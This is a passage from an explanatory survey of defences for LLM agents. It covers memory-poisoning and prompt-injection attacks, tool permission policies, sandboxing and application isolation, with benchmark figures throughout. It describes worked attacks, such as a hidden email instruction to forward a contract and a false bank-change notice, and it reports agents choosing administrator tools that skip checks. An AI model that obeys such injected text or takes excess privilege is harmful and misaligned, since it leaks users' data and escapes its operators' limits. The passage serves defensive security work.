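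In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models by hiding false memories about the user in documents such as news articles and legal filings. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to change how it talked to the user and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. A separate program then chose which memories to load for later requests. It loaded the false memory at least 90% of the time when the request was on a related subject, and at most 18% of the time otherwise. The whole attack, from document to changed behaviour, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks that involved actions.

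These experiments mostly check one later session. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single hostile passage through as many as 60 sessions. They built sequences of tasks from AgentDojo, put the passage in a tool result during the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table gives their results for five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. In the runs with similar tasks, they had tuned the passage to each system. In the runs with mixed tasks, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

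| Memory system | Similar tasks: later tasks affected | Similar tasks: runs affected at least once | Mixed tasks, full memory: later tasks affected | Mixed tasks, full memory: runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 71.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 30.1% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 39.8% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 66.7% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

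Even the highest rate is less than half the rate assumed in the persistence calculation. A full memory helps because harmless entries can be retrieved in place of the hostile one. But an attacker who wants one payment or one contract needs to affect only one later task, and with Memora this happened in 45.2% of runs even when the memory was full.

### Wiping, expiry and separate stores

A component with no memory, such as AgentSandbox's ephemeral agent, cannot act on a poisoned entry from an earlier session. Wiping memory between sessions also removes mistakes the component would otherwise keep relying on, and makes it harder for a component with an unintended aim to pursue a plan over many sessions. However, the wipe has to cover every place the component can write to and later read from, such as draft emails, where it could leave itself a message.

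Expiry is a milder limit. If a compromise in the earlier example lasts ten sessions, counting the one in which it occurs, the expected number of compromised sessions falls from 37 to about 9. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory systems that lets an operator remove entries by age, type, low confidence or lack of recent use. Lack of recent use is a poor criterion against an attacker, because it never removes a poisoned entry that the agent keeps retrieving.

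Copied entries are a more general problem for expiry rules. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the instruction under a later date. In the runs with tuned passages, Yang and colleagues found such copies, or older entries rewritten to include the passage, in 37% to 63% of the sessions where the agent retrieved any poison. An expiry rule therefore has to count an entry's age from the date of its source material.

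Separate stores limit how far a compromise spreads. If the operator divides the 100 sessions equally among five stores, the expected number of compromised sessions is about 10, because each compromise affects only the remaining sessions in its own store. A separate store for each user would stop MINJA from reaching other people, and the MINJA paper recommends isolating memories. Stores can also be separate for each task. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but when all tasks shared one memory in their mixed runs, the agent sometimes carried out an attack aimed at one kind of work, such as banking, while doing another. This happened with four of the five systems. Ordinary code has to choose the store based on the user's identity and the task, because a deceived model could choose the wrong one. The drawback of separating stores by task is that the assistant may not know in one task what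 the employee told it in another.

### Checks on writing

An operator can also check each entry before it enters the store. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested such checks on 1,227 attacks and ten models. Without a defence, 62.55% of attacks produced the answer the attacker wanted. A consistency check on new entries reduced the share to 20.09%, and adding a filter for unusual entries and a check at retrieval reduced it to 10.7%.

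The consistency check worked best against a single, openly harmful entry, where 4.77% of attacks still succeeded. It was much weaker when the attacker split the harmful content over several entries (22.54% succeeded) or wrote an entry that mattered only during a certain later task (27.80%). In one split attack, the attacker mentions on separate occasions that the company has a second server, that this new server is faster, and what its address is. Each statement looks harmless on its own, so a check that examines one entry at a time has little evidence of an attack.

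The details of a write check matter a great deal. In one policy that Torres and colleagues tested, a model rates an entry's type and the reliability of its origin. Ordinary code then computes

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and contact information 0.1, while a client's email has an origin score of 0.5 and an untrusted one 0.2. A new address for a colleague in an untrusted email therefore scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It passes if the model also rates it useful enough, although a false address is the paper's own illustration of the attack. An instruction from a client scores 0.5 and can pass too.

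A stricter policy, which screens entries directly for potential harm, let in an average of 15% of the harmful entries with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers added a check at retrieval, average attack success was below 12% with the three models and 20% with Llama. The assistants' answers became only slightly less accurate. None of the attackers knew about the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work against one who does.

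Pulipaka and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on defences that rely on instructions to the model. They used an automatic method to improve a prompt telling the assistant not to follow instructions in outside documents to save memories. With this prompt, Kimi-K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false memories about behaviour under the original attack and 64.6% after the attack was adapted to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same prompt, stored none under either attack, so the protection depends heavily on the model.

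A false statement can also do damage without containing any instruction. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plainly worded false facts to Aegis, Karunanidhi's own memory system, until they made up 1.2% of its contents. Accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The system's write filter, which caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, blocked none of the 360 false entries. One entry gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. A better detector of hostile language would not help, because catching that error requires access to the correct number.

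Saving less may be more dependable than trying to recognise bad entries. Dash and colleagues ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw saves less and retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of plausible false facts and HERMES stored 64.50%. Multiplying each attack type's storage rate by its rate of later use, then averaging across types, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The two systems also differ in other ways, so their memory policies may not explain the whole gap.

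A person can approve entries instead. In Munirathinam's proposed format, a new entry can stay invisible to the agent until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewing program can also learn to accept a kind of entry automatically after enough consistent decisions. That saves work, but it would also admit a harmful entry that looks routine.

### Source labels and recovery

A memory system should record where each entry came from when it is saved, because an entry's wording is a weak guide to whether it can be trusted. *SMSR* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about how text matching works, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find an entry that passes a fixed filter based only on content. A source label does not guarantee that an entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a digital signature shows which component wrote an entry, but that a hijacked component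 can sign false ones. A label can also be lost when the agent summarises an email and saves the summary as its own work.

It helps to keep the source in the memory entry itself, because "An email from this address claims that the deadline has moved" is true even if the deadline has not moved. *Ground Truth First* reports that when a store recorded outsiders' statements as claims, no planted claim was asserted as fact in 42 trials. The test was small, and the result may not hold against an attacker who adapts to this defence.

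If an attacker compromises the agent's memory, the operator can restore a copy from before the attack. This removes the poisoned entry and everything the agent later derived from it. But the operator has to know when the attack happened, and a dormant entry may be older than the oldest copy. Restoring the copy also deletes every legitimate memory saved after the copy was made, and it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

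Deleting only the suspect entries loses less. In Munirathinam's own benchmark, the record of each entry's source helped most in repairing a poisoned store. Some systems make deletion difficult. Cognee, for example, does not expose its internal record numbers through its normal interface for adding data, so an outside program cannot remove a single record. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found incomplete deletion leaves some of the content behind and described verified forgetting as an open problem.

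### An assistant that has to remember its user

The employee values the office assistant partly because it knows her clients, her habits and her unfinished work. It learned much of this from email, so a rule against trusting anything from outside would make it much less useful. Karunanidhi measured this effect with a system that ranks memories by how well they match the question, minus a penalty for untrusted sources. The original penalty was too small to have a detectable effect. A larger one raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0% when the useful evidence came from trusted sources. But when that evidence came from untrusted sources, the larger penalty excluded all of it, and accuracy fell to 4.2%.

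An operator can decide what to keep based on how much harm a false entry could do. Preferences that an employee has typed or confirmed, such as her language or usual meeting length, are low risk if the system stores them in fixed fields with a short list of permitted values. Free text is riskier even when it looks like a preference, because an entry such as "always copy invoices to this address" is an instruction to send data away.

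Email addresses, bank account numbers, permissions and procedures should stay out of the assistant's memory. The company can keep them in a staff directory or its payment software, where the assistant can read them but not change them. The email about a colleague's new address then fails, as long as the mail tool takes the address from the directory and not from the assistant's notes.

Facts about current work are harder to handle because they change often and usually arrive in messages from other people. The assistant can store a deadline as a claim, with a link to the original email and an expiry date soon after the project ends. A false deadline could still mislead the employee, but she could follow the link and see who sent the email.

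## Limiting what a component can do

An assistant with a short context and an empty memory can still do damage if it can send any file to anyone. In security, a component's capability is the set of actions open to it: the tools it can call, the arguments it may pass to them, the credentials those calls use, and how long the credentials last. People also use the word for how able a model is, for instance how well it writes code, but that is a separate property. A weak model with the payroll password can do far more than a brilliant one whose only tool is a calculator.

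*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an engineer can restrict an agent's actions. The first is which tools the agent has. Others are whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much of the tool's output goes back to the model, and how much authority the agent gives a helper. Developers often stop at the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call by default. With such a framework, the company can decide whether the office assistant may send mail, but it has to write its own check on who receives it.

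### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts such a check between an agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value or a text pattern. When the agent calls a tool, the checker first tests the rules that forbid it and blocks the call if the conditions of any of them hold. Otherwise, it allows the call only if the conditions of an allowing rule hold. The checker is ordinary code, so an attacker cannot use prompt injection to make it ignore a rule.

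Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to summarise the night's mail and send the summary to her colleague Priya. A small policy for this task could have three rules.

| Effect | Tool | Condition on the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | read_emails | The folder is the inbox and the start time is 18:00 yesterday |
| Allow | send_email | The only recipient is Priya and there are no attachments |
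| Forbid | edit_calendar | The guest list includes an address outside the company |

The third is a company rule that applies to every task. It prevents the assistant from leaking a contract in a meeting invitation.

The assistant first calls read_emails for the night's messages, and the checker allows it. One message contains the hidden instruction to find the supplier contract and forward it to the sender. The model follows it and calls search_emails with the words "supplier contract". No rule covers that tool, so the checker blocks the call. The model then tries to send the attacker whatever it has, but the checker blocks that too because the recipient is not Priya. Each time, the assistant receives an error message that restates the original task. It goes back to the summary and sends it to Priya, which the second rule allows.

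Writing the policy by hand for every request would take longer than the task, so Progent has a language model write the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. This first version can be too narrow. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarise recent mail and post the result on Slack, so the first policy could not have allowed the Slack tool.

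Progent therefore considers a change to the policy after each tool call. A model first decides whether that kind of call could make a change necessary, without access to the result of the call. If it could, the model receives the result and proposes a new policy. At this point an attacker's text can influence the proposal, so Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly. If A(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

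A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

and an expansion in every other case. Narrowings take effect at once, while expansions need approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. If the hostile email persuades the policy-writing model to add the attacker as a recipient, the solver classes the change as an expansion, and somebody has the chance to refuse it.

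The guarantee covers only changes that expand permissions. The first policy may still be wrong, and narrowing it can still do harm. If a policy allows messages to any colleague and a misleading email makes the model narrow it to the wrong colleague, Progent applies the change without asking for approval. The attacker gains no new authority, but the assistant can now write only to the wrong person.

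### Progent's results

In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, standing rules allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so that test mostly measured the effect of limiting what the agent could change or send.

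Much of the gain comes from checking the arguments of tool calls. Removing unneeded tools before the task starts let more attacks through than Progent did and reduced utility more. It also did worse than AgentSandbox. A banking agent needs the payment tool to pay the user's bill, but an attacker can use the same tool with a different account number. A rule that fixes the recipient lets the agent pay the bill and blocks the attack.

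The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion, simulating a user who clicks yes to everything, which they call the worst case. As a result, the solver's check prevented nothing in the main test, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies while reading hostile text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects to this reliance on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates a policy. The solver's check addresses the objection only when someone rejects bad expansions.

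When the first policy was never updated, attack success was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a policy written before any hostile text arrived. Attack success was 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few to check. Progent also helped when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4, which was already resistant, cutting attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%.

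Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, including injected text that asked for the policy to allow the attacker's tools, and reported only marginal increases in attack success. Other researchers have since tested Progent independently. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Neither a human nor a machine writing the policy could easily tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Rules written by people who did know reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

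### Three ways to choose the privileges

An administrator can fix an agent's privileges in advance. An attacker who controls only an email cannot change them, and an auditor can read them before the agent runs. But fixed privileges have to cover every task the agent might receive. According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually give an agent every tool and credential that its role might need and leave them in place for every task. An attacker can then use privileges that the current task doesn't need. The office assistant must sometimes write to customers, so a fixed policy also lets it do so while it is summarising mail from strangers.

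The system can instead derive privileges from the user's request, as Progent does for its first policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents with a system called CapScope. Before the agent reads any files or tool output, CapScope uses a prediction of what the task needs to limit the agent's authority for the whole task, and any helper agents draw their authority from within that limit. A model usually writes this kind of policy from the user's words alone, so an attacker can influence it only by getting text into the request. This can happen when people paste in text from web pages, which is why Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, trust the user's intentions but not the full prompt. Vague requests are a more ordinary problem, since a request like "Deal with my inbox" could justify access to almost any tool.

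Coding agents also show that a tool's design affects how easily it can be restricted. CapScope's test agent had four tools, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running commands. The command tool takes a whole command line as its argument, so the software enforcing a rule has to work out what the command would do before allowing or blocking it. Rules about arguments are much easier to write for a tool that does one thing.

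A third method reveals dangerous tools only when the task reaches the point of needing them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. Developers first write a contract for each tool, which states what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is, and what must be confirmed before the agent may have it. The send_email tool, for example, carries high risk and requires a confirmed recipient. At each step the system searches for a path of tools from the current state to the goal, with the lowest value of

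score = total cost of the steps + λ × total risk of the steps,

where low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and λ sets how strongly the operator wants to avoid risk. Suppose each step costs 1, and the system can reach a goal with one high-risk tool or with three low-risk ones. The short path scores 1 + 4λ and the long one scores 3. At λ = 2, the default, the scores are 9 and 3, so the system takes the longer path. It then shows the model only the tools for the next step, and holds back any risky tool whose confirmation is missing. If the path needs such a tool, the system offers a step that can supply the confirmation, or stops and asks for help.

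When a request only asks for a summary, the model never receives a tool for sending mail. The software that runs the calls must also reject any call to a tool the model was not given, because the model can still write out that tool's name. Iyer and Babu list this among their assumptions.

The evaluation tested the method with seven hosted models on 80 purpose-built tasks, with three versions of the injected instruction for each task. Under an earlier method that selects tools by necessity and ignores risk, every model made the dangerous call in 25% of trials. With gating, no model did, and every model still completed all the tasks that properly required a risky tool. The rate was the same for every model because, by design, 20 of the 80 tasks contained a shortcut through a dangerous tool. The experiment confirms that models cannot call a tool that the software withholds, but it doesn't measure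 how often real work would contain such a shortcut.

Under this method, developers write the policy in the contracts, and an attacker's best target is the confirmation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text mark an action as confirmed, attack success went back up to 25%. They therefore require confirmations to come from the user or trusted checks, never from email text. Even a genuine confirmation can be too coarse. In their benchmark, reading an email can mark the recipient as confirmed, but this yes-or-no fact does not restrict the tool to one address. Once the tool is available for a legitimate reply, a hostile message may still get the model to fill in a different recipient. Progent's rules over arguments would help here.

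The methods complement each other. Noyan proposes combining a fixed ceiling on each role's privileges, a classifier that narrows those privileges for the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of privileges. An attacker who influences the classifier still cannot get the agent past the ceiling.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Real services rarely let a company write rules as detailed as those in the office policy. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user grants access in units called scopes, such as read-only access to a calendar, and each scope permits a fixed group of operations. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope system finds the smallest scopes that cover a task.

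The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope does not trust the plan, and only works out what permissions it would take. For each scope *v*, let *x*(*v*) be 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it does not. A solver then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*)

on condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. This needs a solver because scopes overlap: in Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 operations. If the answer goes beyond what the user has already granted, MiniScope asks her, and it then checks each call against the permissions she gave.

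In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email inviting her to a film night. The email also tells the reader to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the permission request she sees changes from read-only access to full access, including the right to delete. She can see that a reply doesn't need this much access and refuse. The defence works only if she reads the request, and people who face many such prompts often stop reading them.

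Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the permissions for invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. With the solver, they also found six existing connections between assistants and real services that had more permissions than they needed.

Which set of permissions is smallest for a task depends on what one counts, however. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to look for tasks with two or more sufficient sets of permissions, where every permission in each set is needed and neither set contains the other. Such tasks made up 29.8% to 33.3% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of those built from Google's resources.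 Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates may differ for the work agents actually do.

Either of two scopes is enough to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The first permits 286 operations in 10 services, some of which can change data. The second permits 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. A solver that counts operations, as MiniScope's does by default, would choose the first. A company worried about leaks might agree, but one worried about tampering would want the second. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute their own weights, but choosing between the scopes is then just as hard for the developers. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

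### Credentials that expire

Least privilege also applies to how long a permission lasts. If the assistant needs a folder for ten minutes but receives access until someone revokes it, every call it makes in those ten minutes may be proper, but it will still have access if a hostile email arrives a month later. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authority an agent still holds after it has finished using it, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a permission.

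MiniScope ties permissions to a session. When a conversation starts, it copies the user's permanent permissions, then adds any she grants during the session. She can allow an action once, for the session, or always. When the session ends, MiniScope keeps only the permanent permissions. The agent attaches a session token to each call, and MiniScope replaces it with the user's real credentials after the call passes the permission check. Anyone who steals the token gets only the access that session permits. Permanent grants are the weak point because they carry over into every later session, even those that don't need them.

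Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft and the access left over after a task. They do much less against a malicious email that takes over the assistant during the task, because the model can act on it within seconds, while the credentials are still valid. A credential should therefore also grant only the permissions the task needs. If it can only read last night's inbox, the attacker cannot use it to send anything.

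### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do, even without an attacker. If they don't, their extra privileges would matter only under attack. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields such as education and healthcare, each with a user's request and six tools. Three tools had low privileges and three had high ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two models and then human reviewers checked this. The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each low-privilege tool returned a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked.

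Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while they still had untried low-privilege ones. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, and the small model Qwen3-4B immediately used an administrator's tool that skipped the university's checks. The table gives the rates for five models, by the kind of excess.

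| Model | Administrator rights | Skipped safety checks | Too much data | Lasting changes | Too many users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 87.1% | 54.5% | 49.5% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 37.4% | 29.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 21.6% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

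These figures describe agents whose tools keep failing, and the failures strongly affect which tools the agents choose. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool at the outset in only 5 scenarios. It did so in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Xu found better behaviour in a setting without failures: in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, six frontier models choosing among sets of permissions picked one that could not be trimmed. An operator who has tested an agent only when its tools work may therefore overestimate how well it behaves.

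General safety training did not stop agents from using more privilege than they needed. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be a separate skill from choosing a low-privilege tool for a legitimate task. Prompting agents to prefer low privileges and to retry before escalating did reduce the excess, though less so once tools began to fail.

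Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first fine-tuned models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised them for escalating early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in general ability. The training used the same pattern of failures as the test, in which a second try always succeeds, so the gain may be smaller where faults are less regular. A rate of 27% is also far too high to rely on, whereas removing the administrator's tool from the enrolment agent prevents it from misusing that tool, whatever its training.

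### Harm within the rules

In the example of the summary for Priya, the hostile email might instead say that a supplier has changed banks, give a new account number, and ask the reader to pass this on to whoever pays the invoices. If the assistant includes this in the summary, the checker will let the message through, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is Priya, and there is no attachment. Priya may then pay the attacker, and she has more reason to believe the message because it came from her colleague's assistant.

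None of these systems is meant to stop this. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, Zhu and colleagues exclude misuse within a granted scope, and Iyer and Babu exclude bad arguments to an authorised tool. This affects the published numbers. Shi and colleagues dropped two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's description could simply falsify it, which would deceive a person too. That is reasonable for a hotel listing but less convincing for an email from a stranger. Priya might well distrust the email if she read it herself, but the assistant's summary removes the signs that would have made her suspicious.

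Tighter rules can catch some of these cases. Progent's conditions can match patterns in text, so a rule could block any message that contains an account number. The attacker could get around this by having the message give a phone number to call for the new account details. A rule can check the form of a tool call's arguments, but not whether a sentence in them is true. Each extra pattern also blocks some legitimate messages.

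It is usually safer not to let the assistant take the consequential step itself. It can save the summary as a draft for the employee to check and send, or the company can rely on the payment software to compare account numbers, as in the earlier invoice example. The second protection is stronger because it does not depend on anyone noticing a false sentence. It also protects against a model that makes a mistake, or one that has an unintended aim and words its messages to suit it. If such a model also writes the policies, it could grant itself more permissions than the task needs from the start, but a fixed limit set by a person would still apply.

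Removing the mail tool altogether would not close the gap. The employee would still read the summary, and she can pay an invoice too.

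## Limiting what a component can communicate with

Limiting a component's tools does not limit the network connections that its code can open. If an office assistant has no mail tool but can run code on a machine with an open network connection, that code can send a supplier contract to anyone. Engineers therefore have to limit the component's connections as well as its tools.

An AI component may connect to the outside network, to other programs on the same machine, and to other AI components. Limiting incoming traffic mostly reduces the attack surface, because it keeps an attacker's text and commands away from the component. Limiting outgoing traffic mostly reduces the blast radius.

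| Connection | What limits on incoming traffic prevent | What limits on outgoing traffic prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outside network | Hostile web pages and direct commands from strangers | Sending data to an attacker, or opening a link through which the attacker gives commands |
| Other programs on the machine | Another program changing the component's instructions or data | The component changing other programs' files or using their privileges |
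| Other AI components | Hostile instructions from a compromised component | Passing such instructions on, or coordinating in secret |

### Egress allowlists

Egress is traffic from a component to systems outside its environment. An egress allowlist names the destinations the component may contact. A proxy, a program that all of the component's network traffic has to pass through, often enforces the list. It refuses connections to any destination not on the list, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to the network. The office assistant's list might contain the company's mail server, calendar and document store. If a hostile email tells the assistant to upload the contract to another site, the proxy blocks the connection.

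*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, treats limits on outbound network connections as mandatory for coding agents. Blocking connections to arbitrary sites stops an attacker from stealing data or taking remote control of the machine, unless the attacker can exploit another flaw. The guidance also recommends restricting DNS lookups to trusted servers, because lookups can carry data out too.

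A short allowlist will block some sites that the agent legitimately needs. NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve each such connection, and choosing the allowlist well so that requests are few enough for people to keep reading them. A company using the agent can also keep a list of forbidden destinations that no employee can override. Each approval should cover only one connection, because a lasting approval would also cover later connections requested by an attacker.

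Engineers cannot easily give a component read-only access to the web. To read a page, the component has to send a request, and the site's owner receives whatever text the request contains. A component that is allowed to read any page can therefore also send data to any site.

### Isolated execution environments

An isolated execution environment, or sandbox, gives a program access to only some of a machine's files, programs and connections. Coding agents need one because they write and run their own code. A checker like Progent can examine the call that starts a program, but it cannot control what the program does next. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits so that they apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

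Inside the sandbox, the agent can read and write freely in its workspace, the folder that holds the current project. The operating system blocks writes anywhere else. The agent's own configuration files need protection even inside the workspace, because they shape its later behaviour and some contain commands that run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends that only a person edit them, by hand.

An ordinary sandbox shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can undo the isolation. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives stronger protection. The guidance also recommends managing how long a sandbox lasts, so that code and secrets do not accumulate in it.

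The agent's output eventually leaves the sandbox. A developer who copies the agent's code into a product runs it with the product's privileges. NVIDIA leaves the risk of wrong or manipulated output to the user.

### Tools that interfere with one another

A sandbox around the whole assistant does not protect its tools from one another. The model normally reads all its tools' descriptions in one context, and one tool's description can influence how the model uses the others. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao, Cui et al., 2025) tested how far a malicious tool could exploit this. The attacker describes the malicious tool as helping a popular one, for example by preparing its input, so the model calls the malicious tool whenever it needs the popular one. The malicious tool can then collect the data that passes through it or alter the results.

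In one example, the researchers targeted a YouTube search tool that takes its input in an unusual format. They wrote a second tool and presented it as a way to produce that format. It worked as described, except that when a search mentioned a certain political candidate, it substituted a search for a scandal about that candidate.

The researchers built a scanner that automatically generated such malicious tools and ran it against 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. The malicious tool entered the sequence of calls for at least 75% of the targets. Among those, it could collect data in 72% and alter information in 68%, or roughly 54% and 51% of all 66 tools.

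The 75% is the share of tools that a malicious tool in the same agent could attach itself to, not the share that contain a flaw or the share of agents that an outsider can attack. The attack assumes that a developer has already installed the malicious tool, which is plausible because developers take many tools from public collections with uneven checks. Li and colleagues found four earlier kinds of defence ineffective: filtering out unneeded tools, detecting hostile text in tool outputs, adding warnings to the prompt, and restricting the data that tools receive. Their list of tested defences does not include isolating the tools from one another.

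### IsolateGPT

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built *IsolateGPT*, a system that isolates applications in this way. Each application runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model instance and memory. Spokes cannot contact one another directly and have to send every message through a central hub. Ordinary code in the hub and in each spoke, not a model, carries the messages.

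Suppose a user asks the system to email a report stored on her cloud drive. A planning language model in the hub reads her request and the descriptions of the installed applications, then lists the applications the task should need. The hub then starts the email spoke. When that spoke needs the file, it requests the relevant function from the hub, which replies with the format that a request must follow. Before passing the request to the drive's spoke, the hub checks it against the plan and asks the user for permission, adding a warning if the request was not in the plan. The drive's spoke returns the file through the hub, again with the user's permission.

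Like Progent's first policy, the plan is finished before any application processes outside content. The message formats also help, because code can check that a field contains only a date or a whole number, which leaves no room for an instruction. Free text could contain one, so the user has to approve it or set a standing permission.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version of the same system without isolation. They ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from an existing benchmark. An attack on IsolateGPT can succeed only if the user grants permission, so for that system they counted permission requests instead of successes. The table combines their categories, weighting each by its number of attacks.

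| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded without isolation | Led to a permission request in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an application do harm | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Stealing data from an application | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Stealing data stored by the system | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Every one of these permission requests carried a warning. If *a* is the share of them that the user approves anyway, the attack success rate is at most

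7.6% × *a*.

Even a user who approved everything would be safer than one without isolation. How often people ignore the warning probably depends on how often it also appears on legitimate requests. The rates for stored data are low partly because the benchmark's attacks requested data under names that the system did not always use.

Some of the benefit of isolation requires no decision by the user. In one test, a ride-hailing application contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare. Without isolation, the model followed it and reported the inflated price. In IsolateGPT, the instruction had no effect outside the application's own spoke. Isolation also helped when there was no attack. When a user gave a health application details of his heart surgery and later booked a flight, the system without isolation passed the medical details to the travel application. IsolateGPT asked for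 permission, and when the user refused, the travel application had to ask him for his details again.

The two systems completed the researchers' test requests equally well. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on 75.73% of requests. The delay grew with the number of applications. IsolateGPT raised the average time from 32 to 39 seconds for requests that needed one application, and from 58 to 127 seconds for those that needed more than ten. These times exclude how long users would take to decide on permissions, because the researchers granted every permission automatically. On a tenth of the requests, running IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. IsolateGPT was an unoptimised prototype that started each application afresh, so a finished product might do better.

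IsolateGPT is not meant to stop an attack that stays inside one application. If the supplier contract is in the employee's mailbox, a hostile email can take over the mail application, which already has the contract and can send messages. The only remaining safeguard is that the user must confirm any irreversible action, such as sending an email. If the contract is on the company's drive instead, the mail application must also get a request for it past the hub.

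### The reach of permitted contacts

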